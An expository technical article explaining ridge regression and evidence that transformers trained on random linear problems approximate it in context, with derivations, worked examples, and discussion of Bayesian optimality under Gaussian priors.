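# Ridge regression as a learning rule for in-context linear regression

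## Learning a linear function from a prompt

Ridge regression fits a linear function to data by finding weights that are small and give a small squared error. Statisticians have used it since 1970 to handle noisy or scarce data. When researchers train a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, on many random linear problems, its predictions on a new problem are close to those of ridge regression, even though nobody programmed the method into it.

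This behaviour is an example of in-context learning, in which a trained model uses examples in its prompt to improve its predictions while its weights stay unchanged. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the prompt and let the model continue the text. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", for instance, such a model produces "dog". They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training text. This is hard to settle for language tasks, since a large training corpus already contains many French and English word pairs. There is much less doubt with random linear functions, because the experimenter generates every function the model is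 given.

### The prompt and the two levels of learning

A linear function of d numbers has the form y = wᵀx. Here x is a list of d inputs, w is a list of d weights, and wᵀx multiplies them pairwise and adds up the products. To make a prompt, the experimenter draws a weight vector w at random and hides it, draws inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and computes the answers yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise (zero in the simplest version). The prompt is the sequence

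x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_q

The pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the prompt examples, and the model must predict the answer to the query x_q. Stacking the inputs as rows gives an n × d matrix X, and stacking the answers gives a vector y.

Suppose d = 2 and there is no noise. If the input (1, 0) has the answer 3 and the input (0, 1) has the answer −1, then w must be (3, −1), so the query (2, 1) has the answer 5.

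This test comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022). Most later work has kept their set-up, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*.

"Weights" has two meanings here. The weight vector w belongs to the problem and changes with every prompt. The model's trained weights, often written θ, are the millions of numbers inside the network, and they change only during training. So learning happens at two levels. At the outer level, training runs through millions of prompts, each with its own hidden w, and adjusts θ after every batch to reduce the average squared error (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the model's prediction. At the inner level, θ is fixed, and whatever the model learns about the current w exists only in the intermediate numbers it computes while processing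 the prompt. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, stress that nobody specifies the inner procedure. Training rewards good predictions, and the procedure that produces them exists only implicitly in θ.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors called tokens. Garg and colleagues made each xᵢ and each yᵢ a separate token. Theoretical work more often combines each pair into one token and writes the prompt as a matrix with columns (xᵢ, yᵢ), plus a last column (x_q, 0), where the zero marks the missing answer.

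The network consists of layers, each of which turns the sequence of vectors into a new sequence of the same length. The number of layers is the depth, and the number of coordinates in each vector is the width. The layers run one after another, so a procedure with many successive steps needs either many layers or layers that do several steps at once. Within a layer, a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens.

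Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave attention its standard form. From each token j the layer computes, by multiplication with trained matrices, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and from the token i that is to receive information it computes a vector qᵢ. (The usual name for qᵢ is also "query", but it has nothing to do with the query input x_q as such; every token has one.) The output at token i is

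Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√m) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ·kᵣ/√m),

where m is the number of coordinates in a key. The exponential and the division together make up the softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Token i therefore receives a weighted average of the values, and tokens whose keys have a large dot product with qᵢ dominate it. A layer usually runs several such operations, or heads, side by side.

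A causal mask restricts the sums to positions j ≤ i, so the output at the position of xᵢ can depend only on xᵢ and the pairs before it. A single pass over a prompt of 40 pairs therefore yields a prediction after no examples, after one, after two, and so on. Garg and colleagues averaged the error over all these prefixes during training, so their model had to predict well from short prompts as well as long ones.

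Much of the theory replaces the softmax with something simpler. To make transformers faster, *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exponential with a dot product φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ), where φ transforms the queries and keys. The layer can then keep a running sum of the products φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and multiply it by each φ(qᵢ) once, so computation grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically. Studies of in-context learning usually also drop the normalising division. Linear attention in this sense outputs Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ, a sum of values weighted by dot products.

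Linear attention suits regression because the layer depends on the prompt through the product ZZᵀ, where Z is the prompt matrix with columns (xᵢ, yᵢ). This product contains the sums Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and Σ yᵢxᵢ, the two quantities used to compute the least-squares solution. However, Chen and colleagues argue that softmax attention mixes the prompt examples and the query in a way that linear attention does not, so a theorem about linear attention may not hold for the transformers in common use.

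### Least squares, one gradient step, and too few examples

The standard way to estimate w is ordinary least squares, which picks the vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples, ‖Xw − y‖². With at least d examples whose inputs point in enough different directions, exactly one vector does this, namely (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Without noise it equals the hidden w. (Ridge regression modifies this formula by adding a penalty on large weights.)

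Gradient descent reaches the same place in small steps. It starts from some guess and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

w ← w − η · (1/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y),

where η is the step size. Starting from w = 0, one step gives (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query is (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q). Each answer counts in proportion to the dot product between its input and the query, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes in comparing the step with attention. One step is crude, however. It treats the inputs as if they were evenly spread and uncorrelated, and in a short prompt they never quite are.

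With fewer examples than dimensions, the data no longer determine w. Suppose the two-dimensional prompt above contains only its first example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. Every vector (3, c) fits it perfectly, and for the query (2, 1) these vectors predict 6 + c, which can be any number at all. A prediction now depends on the learning rule:

- Minimum-norm least squares takes the shortest vector that fits, (3, 0), and predicts 6.
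- One gradient step from zero with η = 0.25 gives the vector (0.75, 0) and predicts 1.5.
- A nearest-neighbour rule copies the answer of the closest example and predicts 3.

The prompt supports the true answer, 5, no better than any of these. If w fits the examples, so does w plus any vector orthogonal to all the inputs. Akyürek and colleagues based their experiments on this ambiguity because, in their words, "different valid learning rules will give different predictions". Long noiseless prompts are of little use for identifying which rule a model follows, because every sensible rule gives the same w. Short prompts, where n is less than d, and noisy prompts make it possible to tell the rules apart.

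### How close a trained transformer comes

Garg and colleagues set d = 20, drew every input and weight vector from a standard Gaussian distribution, and added no noise to the outputs. Their model used a small version of the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, with 12 layers, 8 heads, width 256 and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch, without any text, for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 fresh prompts, or about 32 million weight vectors in all. Training took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card. To speed it up, they began with prompts that used only 5 of the 20 dimensions and 11 pairs, then raised both numbers step by step.

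They compared the model with three simple methods: minimum-norm least squares, which is optimal for this noiseless Gaussian problem; nearest neighbours; and an estimate of w that averages the products yᵢxᵢ. That average equals one gradient step from zero with η = 1. They divided the squared error by d, so that always predicting zero scores 1.

The transformer's error fell along nearly the same curve as that of least squares and stayed far below the other two. At 20 examples, least squares reaches zero error, while the model's error was 0.02, falling to 0.0006 at 40 examples. The trained model therefore cannot be taking just a single plain gradient step. On short prompts, the best possible prediction uses only the part of w that lies in the directions the inputs cover, which minimum-norm least squares also recovers. With 10 examples, half of the variance in the answer cannot be predicted by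 any method. Garg and colleagues found the weight vector the model was in effect using by measuring how its prediction changed as they varied the query slightly. This vector pointed almost exactly along the recoverable part of w.

Memorizing the training set does not explain the result. Even the best match among the model's 32 million training vectors would have given an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times larger than the model's error at 40 examples.

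Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model. Exact least squares would have had zero error in every row below.

| Change to the test prompts | Error at 20 examples | Error at 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Each coordinate keeps one sign across all example inputs | 0.062 | 0.004 |
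| Weight vector three times as large | – | 0.0278 |
| Inputs twice as large | – | 0.043 |
| Inputs three times as large | – | 0.58 |
| Inputs a third as large | – | 0.30 |

When some directions of the input varied much more than others, the model matched least squares up to 10 examples and then stopped improving. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the answers, the model again followed least squares over most of the range, although ridge regression with a suitable penalty predicts better on noisy answers. The model had been trained only on noiseless prompts, so nothing in its training favored such a penalty.

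The failures at unfamiliar scales matter because least squares is as exact for large inputs as for small ones. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) tested more than 30 small transformers trained on one-dimensional functions ax + b, with a, b and x drawn from a standard Gaussian. On prompts of the same kind, the error was close to zero. When a and b had three times the training spread, a model with 12 layers and 8 heads had a mean squared error of 0.3, compared with 19 for always answering zero. At ten times the spread, the model's error was 73.5, compared with 199 for always answering zero and 4 for averaging the three nearest neighbours. The models' outputs also levelled off at what Naim and colleagues call "boundary values", near the largest and smallest numbers in the training data.

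Naim and colleagues conclude that their models do not perform linear regression at all, but their results do not require so strong a conclusion. At three times the spread, their model still removed more than 98 per cent of the error. This is roughly consistent with the mild loss of accuracy that Garg and colleagues saw when they tripled the weights, and the two studies differ mostly in how far beyond the training range they tested. The errors rule out an exact procedure that works at any scale, but the models may still use an approximate one that is accurate over the range of numbers seen in training.

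Even a perfect match in predictions would not identify the procedure a network uses. Gradient descent from zero, run long enough with a small step, converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution, so a network that takes many such steps and a network that inverts a matrix can give the same answers. Inversion seems harder for a transformer because it requires division, whereas linear attention only multiplies and adds. Researchers have constructed by hand several sets of weights that would let a transformer carry out one method or the other, but Hagiwara (2026) writes in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* that it is still unclear whether training produces them. Which rule maps the prompt to the prediction is therefore a separate question from how the network computes it.

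## The ridge estimator and its closed form

Besides leaving the weights undetermined on short prompts, ordinary least squares fits the noise in the answers as well as the signal. The penalty in ridge regression addresses both problems. The method picks the w that minimises

L(w) = ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The ridge parameter λ sets how much a long weight vector costs relative to a poor fit. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and ordinary least squares remains.

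### Deriving the formula

Multiplying out the squares gives

L(w) = yᵀy − 2wᵀXᵀy + wᵀXᵀXw + λwᵀw.

The gradient, which lists the slope of L with respect to each weight, is

∇L(w) = −2Xᵀy + 2XᵀXw + 2λw.

At the minimum every slope is zero. Dividing by two and collecting the terms that contain w gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The last step requires the inverse to exist. A square matrix has no inverse if it turns some non-zero vector v into zero, and XᵀX does so whenever the examples miss a direction entirely: if v is orthogonal to every input, then Xv = 0. Adding λI removes the problem. As Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show,

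vᵀ(XᵀX + λI)v = ‖Xv‖² + λ‖v‖²,

and for any λ > 0 the right-hand side is positive for every non-zero v. The inverse therefore exists for every prompt, even one with a single example. The same fact means that L curves upwards in all directions, so ŵ is its only minimum.

Suppose a prompt gives the input (2, 0) with the answer 4 and the input (0, 1) with the answer 1, and the query is (1, 1). Then XᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and Xᵀy = (8, 1). Least squares divides 8 by 4 and 1 by 1, which gives the weights (2, 1) and the prediction 3. Ridge with λ = 1 divides 8 by 5 and 1 by 2, which gives the weights (1.6, 0.5) and the prediction 2.1. The ridge weights no longer fit the examples exactly, giving 3.2 instead of 4 and 0.5 instead of 1.

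*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes how ordinary least squares produces the ridge weights if one adds d invented examples to the data, one along each coordinate axis, with inputs of length √λ and answers of zero. For the prompt above with λ = 1, the invented examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with the answer 0. They add 1 to each diagonal entry of XᵀX and leave Xᵀy unchanged. So λ acts like a fixed amount of evidence, equal in every direction, that the answer is zero, and the real examples have to outweigh it.

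A different formulation replaces the penalty with a limit on length:

minimise ‖y − Xw‖² subject to ‖w‖ ≤ c.

Every ridge solution solves this problem when c equals its own length, because any vector that fitted better without being longer would also have a lower L. For any positive c less than the length of the minimum-norm least-squares solution, some λ > 0 gives the same answer. In two dimensions, the weight vectors with equal squared error form an ellipse around the least-squares solution, and the allowed vectors fill a circle around zero. The ridge solution is the point where the ellipse, as it grows, first touches the circle. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) uses this picture to explain the method. In the worked prompt, λ = 1 corresponds to c ≈ 1.68, while the least-squares vector has length 2.24. The match between λ and c depends on the data, so a model that applied the same λ to every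 prompt would not be holding its weight vectors to the same maximum length.

### From integral equations to correlated variables

Penalties of this kind predate their use in statistics. In the early 1960s David Phillips and the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov separately studied integral equations for recovering an unknown function from smoothed measurements of it. Very different functions can produce almost the same measurements, so a small measurement error can change the answer greatly. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. Phillips and Tikhonov made them solvable by penalising rough or large solutions, and numerical analysts still call ridge regression Tikhonov regularization.

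Arthur Hoerl, of the University of Delaware, and Robert Kennard, of the chemical company DuPont, reached the same formula through data analysis. *Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) addresses the problem of correlated input variables. For example, if temperature and pressure in a reactor nearly always rise together, the records contain clear evidence of what happens when both rise, but little about what happens when only one does. Least squares still assigns each variable its own coefficient, and these coefficients are often far too large or have the wrong sign, so they make no sense as chemistry or engineering. Dropping one variable avoids this problem, but the engineer then doesn't know what effect that variable has.

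In 1962, Hoerl suggested adding a constant to the diagonal of XᵀX. Bandeira and colleagues trace the name "ridge" to the long, flat trough that correlated variables produce in the squared error, but Hoerl and Kennard said it came from ridge analysis, Hoerl's earlier work on quadratic response functions, which used similar mathematics. They recommended plotting all the coefficients against λ and choosing a value at which the coefficients had stabilized and the fit was still reasonable.

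### Shrinkage along each direction

With two inputs along the coordinate axes, ridge changes each weight separately. The same is true of any prompt after a suitable rotation. Because XᵀX is symmetric, it has d eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, which are directions at right angles to one another that the matrix only stretches:

XᵀXvⱼ = sⱼvⱼ.

The stretching factor sⱼ is the eigenvalue. If vⱼ has length one, sⱼ = ‖Xvⱼ‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ·vⱼ)², so the eigenvalue measures how far the prompt inputs extend along vⱼ in total. A large eigenvalue means the prompt samples that direction well, and zero means no input has a component along it.

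Adding λI keeps the eigenvectors and raises every eigenvalue by λ. Write bⱼ for the component of Xᵀy along vⱼ. The least-squares solution has the component bⱼ/sⱼ in that direction, and the ridge solution has bⱼ/(sⱼ + λ). Therefore

ridge component = sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ) × least-squares component.

In the worked prompt the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so with λ = 1 the factors are 0.8 and 0.5, which shrink (2, 1) to (1.6, 0.5). In general, ridge shrinks weakly sampled directions much more than well-sampled ones. A direction whose eigenvalue s is 10λ keeps 91 per cent of its least-squares component, one with s = λ keeps half, and one with s = λ/10 keeps 9 per cent.

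Uneven sampling is the normal case even when an experimenter draws inputs evenly. For 40 standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the setting in which Garg and colleagues tested their longest prompts, the eigenvalues typically run from about 4 to somewhat over 100. They grow roughly in proportion to n as the prompt gets longer, so a fixed λ matters less and less, and ridge and least squares end up with the same weights. (Some papers divide the squared error by n but leave the penalty as it is. Their λ has to be multiplied by n to match the one used here.)

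When sⱼ = 0, bⱼ is also zero, and ridge puts no weight on that direction whatever the value of λ. As λ shrinks towards zero, the factors for all other directions approach one, and the ridge estimate approaches the minimum-norm least-squares solution. This solution fits the data as well as possible and has no component in the unsampled directions. For the earlier prompt with the single example (1, 0) and the answer 3, ridge gives (3/(1 + λ), 0), which tends to (3, 0). The comparison with minimum-norm least squares in the noiseless experiments was therefore a comparison with the limiting case of ridge.

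Adding λ to each eigenvalue also makes the computation easier, because it lowers the condition number from s_max/s_min to (s_max + λ)/(s_min + λ). With eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, λ = 1 reduces it from 10,000 to 100. Rounding errors then affect the inverse less, and iterative methods need fewer steps to compute it. Both effects would help a network with limited precision and a fixed number of layers.

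### Bias, variance and degrees of freedom

Ridge is useful only where the least-squares estimate is unreliable, because shrinking a correct estimate makes it wrong. Suppose y = Xw + ε, where the noise has variance σ², and let αⱼ be the component of the true w along vⱼ. The least-squares estimate of αⱼ is right on average, but its variance is σ²/sⱼ. With σ = 1 and sⱼ = 0.01, the typical error is 10, however small αⱼ is. Hoerl and Kennard show that these errors also make the squared length of the least-squares solution exceed that of the true w by σ²Σ 1/sⱼ on average, which is a reason to look for a better estimate among shorter vectors.

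Ridge multiplies both the signal and the noise by sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ). The average estimate is now off by −λαⱼ/(sⱼ + λ), which is the bias, and the variance falls to σ²sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)². The expected squared error along vⱼ is the squared bias plus the variance:

(λ²αⱼ² + σ²sⱼ)/(sⱼ + λ)².

For an unsampled direction this equals αⱼ² at every λ > 0, since no amount of shrinkage can recover what the prompt does not contain. For a sampled direction, the derivative with respect to λ is

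2sⱼ(λαⱼ² − σ²)/(sⱼ + λ)³,

which is negative as long as λ is below σ²/αⱼ². So if λ is smaller than the smallest of these thresholds, ridge has a lower expected error than least squares in every sampled direction at once. Hoerl and Kennard proved in this way that, for noisy data with correlated or uncorrelated variables, some λ > 0 always improves on least squares.

Statisticians usually choose λ by cross-validation, because the theorem's thresholds depend on the unknown w and so cannot be computed. They set aside a fifth or a tenth of the data, fit the rest with several values of λ, measure the error on the part set aside, and repeat until every part has been set aside once. If the weights come from a known Gaussian distribution, the best λ follows from that distribution and the noise. Without noise, all the thresholds are zero, and any shrinkage along a sampled direction only adds error.

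Ridge can improve greatly on least squares. Hastie simulated a linear problem with 100 examples and 54 variables, whose signal had 3.3 times the variance of the noise. The least-squares coefficients were "wild but unbiased", while ridge with a well-chosen λ gave estimates much closer to the true coefficients and predicted better.

In another of Hastie's simulations, the number of examples stayed at 100 while the number of fitted coefficients grew from 10 to 271. The test error of minimum-norm least squares rose to around 2,000 when the two numbers were about equal, then fell. The error of ridge, with the best λ at each size, stayed fairly flat. Near the point where the two numbers are equal, XᵀX tends to have some eigenvalues very close to zero, and least squares divides by them. An in-context learner passes through the same point as its prompt grows from fewer than d examples to more than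 d. Noisy prompts of about d examples are therefore useful for distinguishing a model that follows least squares from one that follows ridge.

Shrinkage also reduces the number of parameters that the fit uses in effect. Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) defines this number as the sum of the covariances between each answer yᵢ and its fitted value ŷᵢ, divided by σ². It measures how closely the fitted values follow the noise in their own answers. For any method whose fitted values have the form ŷ = Sy, with S independent of y, the sum equals the trace of S, the total of its diagonal entries. Ridge has S = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, so its effective degrees of freedom are

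Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ).

In the worked prompt, the degrees of freedom are 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, compared with 2 for least squares. The expected squared error on fresh answers at the same inputs exceeds the expected error on the original answers by 2σ²/n times the degrees of freedom. Some of the apparent gain from fitting the prompt more closely therefore does not carry over to fresh answers.

### The dual form

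The condition that the gradient is zero also leads to a second version of the formula. Rearranged, it reads λŵ = Xᵀ(y − Xŵ). The ridge weights are therefore a combination of the prompt inputs,

ŵ = Xᵀa, with a = (y − Xŵ)/λ.

Replacing Xŵ by XXᵀa gives λa = y − XXᵀa. Solving for a gives (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, and so

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

This dual form gives exactly the same weights as the original formula, but it inverts an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one, which is cheaper when the examples are fewer than the dimensions. The entry of XXᵀ in row i and column k is the dot product xᵢ·xₖ. The prediction for the query is

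ŷ = Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ·x_q).

The inputs now appear only in dot products. The kernel trick, as Hastie explains, replaces these with another suitable measure of similarity, so that the same method can fit curved functions. The coefficient aᵢ is the error that remains on example i, divided by λ.

For the worked prompt, x₁·x₁ = 4, x₂·x₂ = 1 and x₁·x₂ = 0. With λ = 1, the matrix XXᵀ + λI is diagonal with entries 5 and 2, so a = (4/5, 1/2) = (0.8, 0.5). These are the errors left over above, 4 − 3.2 and 1 − 0.5. The dot products with the query (1, 1) are 2 and 1, so the prediction is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1, as before.

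The sum over examples has the same form as the output of linear attention. If the query token supplies x_q, and each example token supplies xᵢ as its key and aᵢ as its value, one linear attention head produces the ridge prediction exactly. The values are difficult to obtain because each aᵢ generally depends on all the examples, including their overlaps with one another. A head that uses the raw answer yᵢ as the value computes only the gradient-step prediction, Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q) up to a constant.

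Repeating an example shows how the overlaps affect the ridge estimate. With the single example (1, 0) and the answer 3, the plain sum Σ yᵢxᵢ gives a first weight of 3, and ridge with λ = 1 gives 1.5. If the same example appears twice, the plain sum doubles to 6, but the ridge weight rises only to 2. The inverse matrix lowers each aᵢ from 1.5 to 1 because both copies contribute to the same fitted answer. A transformer that follows ridge has to make this correction somewhere, for instance in layers before the one that reads out the prediction. The correction becomes unimportant only when λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, in which case aᵢ is close to yᵢ/λ and ridge reduces to a single small gradient step.

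Softmax attention does not have the ridge sum built into it as linear attention does. A softmax head outputs a weighted average, so if it reads the raw answers, its output must stay within their range. In the worked prompt, the answers are 4 and 1, but ridge predicts −1.6 for the query (−1, 0), which such a head cannot produce. A transformer can get around this limit by combining several heads and transforming the values.

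### What an experimenter can check from outside

An experimenter can test some consequences of the formula by editing prompts, without looking inside the network. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the worked prompt and to altered versions of it. The gradient step starts from zero with η = 0.5 and uses the error averaged over the examples.

| Prompt | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 | One gradient step | Nearest neighbour |
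|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, query (1, 1) | 3 | 2.1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Examples in reverse order | 3 | 2.1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Both answers doubled | 6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Every example repeated once | 3 | 2.44 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Query (1, 0) | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Query (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The ridge estimate does not depend on the order of the examples because XᵀX = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and Xᵀy = Σ yᵢxᵢ are sums. A transformer with a causal mask is not guaranteed to have this property, since its early tokens cannot receive information from later ones. All four rules in the table are order-independent, so a model whose predictions stay the same when the examples are reordered is not necessarily following ridge. Such a result is, however, evidence against procedures that update their weights after one example at a time in a single pass, because these generally depend on which example comes last.

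For fixed X and λ, the ridge prediction is also linear in y. Doubling all the answers doubles the prediction, and adding two sets of answers for the same inputs adds their predictions. In the worked prompt, raising the first answer by 1 always raises the prediction by 0.4, whatever the answers were before. The other three rules are also linear in y. Linearity fails for the lasso, a relative of ridge that penalises the absolute sizes of the weights and sets some of them to zero. It also fails for a learner that uses the answers to choose λ, and for one that matches the prompt to a list of stored weight vectors, since a small change in y can switch the match from one vector to another. The ceilings on output that Naim and colleagues found in their models also break linearity, at least for large answers.

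The way the weights shrink is the most informative of the three signs. An experimenter can vary the query to find the weights a model effectively uses, as Garg and colleagues did, and then divide their component along each eigenvector by the least-squares component. Under ridge, the ratio for a direction with eigenvalue s must equal s/(s + λ), with the same λ for all directions. In the worked prompt, the ratios are 0.8 for s = 4 and 0.5 for s = 1, and both give λ = 1. If a rule multiplied the whole least-squares vector by 0.8, the ratios would imply λ = 1 in the first direction and λ = 0.25 in the second, so the experimenter could reject ridge. Repeating every example once provides another check, because it doubles each eigenvalue and so weakens the shrinkage. This changes the ridge prediction from 2.1 to 2.44 but doesn't change the predictions of the other three rules.

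A single prompt is not enough to distinguish ridge from gradient descent, because λ can be chosen to fit the result. On the earlier prompt with one example, ridge with λ = 3 gives the weights (0.75, 0), exactly the result of one gradient step with η = 0.25. Gradient descent stopped after several steps is even harder to distinguish from ridge, because it also shrinks weakly sampled directions the most. Telling them apart requires prompts with a wide range of eigenvalues and measurements precise enough to show whether the ratios follow s/(s + λ).

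## Why ridge can be the best prediction, and where λ comes from

When the weight vectors and the noise in the training prompts both come from Gaussian distributions, ridge regression predicts with the lowest possible average squared error, and the two variances determine λ.

### The proof in two steps

Suppose the experimenter draws each weight in w independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every answer. The prior is the distribution of w before any data, and the posterior is its distribution given the prompt.

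The first step finds the best prediction for a given prompt and query. Let m be the average of the possible answers y_q, weighted by their probability given the prompt. For any prediction ŷ,

E[(y_q − ŷ)² | prompt, x_q] = Var(y_q | prompt, x_q) + (m − ŷ)².

The variance term doesn't depend on ŷ, and the other term is zero only when ŷ = m, the posterior mean. Predicting m therefore gives the lowest expected error on each prompt, and so also the lowest average error over all prompts. Because the noise has mean zero, m equals E[w | prompt]ᵀx_q.

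The second step computes the posterior mean of w. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the answers:

exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²) · exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²) = exp(−[‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²] / 2σ²).

The expression in square brackets is the ridge objective L(w) with λ = σ²/τ². Since L is quadratic, it equals L(ŵ) + (w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − ŵ), where ŵ is the ridge solution. The posterior is therefore a Gaussian with its centre at ŵ, and

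E[w | prompt] = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Akyürek and colleagues used this result to predict which λ makes ridge regression match a trained model's predictions. The result describes the target of training, which a network reaches only if it is large enough and training succeeds.

So λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. If both variances are 1, then λ = 1, and the best prediction for the worked prompt is the ridge prediction of 2.1. As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and the best predictor becomes minimum-norm least squares, which the models Garg and colleagues trained on noiseless data came close to matching.

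The same λ also resolves a difficulty in Hoerl and Kennard's theorem, whose thresholds σ²/αⱼ² depend on the unknown weights. Under the prior, αⱼ² has the average τ², so the expected squared error along the direction vⱼ becomes

(λ²τ² + σ²sⱼ)/(sⱼ + λ)².

This is lowest at λ = σ²/τ² for every positive eigenvalue sⱼ. The same λ is therefore best for all directions and all prompt lengths, so a model can keep it fixed for 5 examples or 40 without losing accuracy.

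### What the proof assumes

The proof treats X as given, so the inputs may be skewed or correlated with one another, as long as they carry no information about w. Ridge minimises the expected absolute error as well as the expected squared error, because a Gaussian posterior is symmetric and so its mean is also its median.

The prior matters much more. If the weights have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the posterior mean, which *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives in full, can be written as

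(XᵀX + σ²Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀy + σ²Σ₀⁻¹μ₀).

A matrix now replaces the single number λ, and the estimate shrinks towards μ₀ instead of zero. The earlier prompt had a single example, (1, 0), with the answer 3. If the noise and both weights have variance 1, ordinary ridge gives (1.5, 0). If the two weights also have a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate is (1.5, 0.75), because evidence that one weight is large is also evidence about the other. For the query (2, 1), the prediction rises from 3 to 3.75.

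If the prior is not Gaussian, changing the penalty matrix is not enough to make ridge the best predictor. Suppose a single weight is zero with probability one half and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9, and we see one example with input 1, label y and noise variance 1. If the weight is known to be non-zero, its posterior mean is 0.9y. The best estimate multiplies this by the probability, given y, that the weight is non-zero. For y = 1 that probability is 0.33 and the estimate is 0.30. For y = 4 the probability is 0.998 and the estimate is 3.59. The estimate grows about twelvefold when y grows fourfold, so ridge, which is linear in y, cannot match it.

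*Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (Barnes, Dytso and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for an unknown vector observed with Gaussian noise. Regression takes this form after rescaling, once the prompt inputs span all d directions. If the loss is the error raised to a power between 1 and 2, the best estimator is linear only for a Gaussian prior. For powers above 2, infinitely many other priors also make the best estimator linear.

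A linear rule can still be optimal by coincidence when the noise is not Gaussian. If a single weight and the noise have the same distribution, and the input is 1, then y is the sum of two interchangeable numbers, so the best estimate of each is y/2. But this depends on the signal and the noise being equally strong. Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose (2011), in *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation*, show that the best estimator is linear at more than one signal-to-noise ratio only if both distributions are Gaussian. Larger inputs raise this ratio, so ridge can be the best predictor for every kind of prompt only in the Gaussian case.

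If the weights have mean zero and covariance τ²I, and the noise is independent with mean zero and variance σ², ridge with λ = σ²/τ² still has the lowest expected squared error of any rule linear in y, whatever the shapes of the distributions. This is because the expected squared error of a linear rule depends only on means and variances. A model that beats ridge on such data must be non-linear in y.

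The Gaussian prior is also special because the posterior covariance of w, σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, does not contain y, so the inputs alone determine how much uncertainty remains. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, connect this property with the number of layers a network needs. They limit the total information the tokens can exchange and show that splitting this exchange over several layers helps only if the results of one layer affect what the next should measure. Under a Gaussian prior they don't, and one layer is optimal. Depth helps under a tree-shaped prior, where w combines the coordinates along one path through a binary tree, because early layers can find the branch and later layers can concentrate on it. Linear attention models they trained behaved as predicted. Their analysis assumes very long prompts with uncorrelated inputs, for which XᵀX is nearly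 a multiple of the identity and inverting XᵀX + λI is nearly division by a scalar. It therefore does not imply that one layer is enough for short prompts.

### Trained models on non-Gaussian data

In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained models with Garg and colleagues' architecture on several kinds of non-Gaussian data. They compared the models with least squares, ridge and a regression that minimises the sum of absolute errors.

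The transformer stayed close to the baselines when the inputs came from a skewed gamma distribution and when each input was correlated with the one before it. Cao and colleagues say correlated inputs violate the assumptions of classical estimators, but the proof above does not require independent inputs. Ridge remains the best predictor here, so the transformer could not improve on it.

The distribution of the weights mattered more. On noiseless prompts with weights drawn uniformly from a sphere, the transformer again matched least squares. Symmetry explains this. The part of w in the unsampled directions is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its posterior mean is zero and minimum-norm least squares is exactly optimal. Noiseless prompts therefore cannot distinguish a Gaussian prior from any other prior that is the same in all directions.

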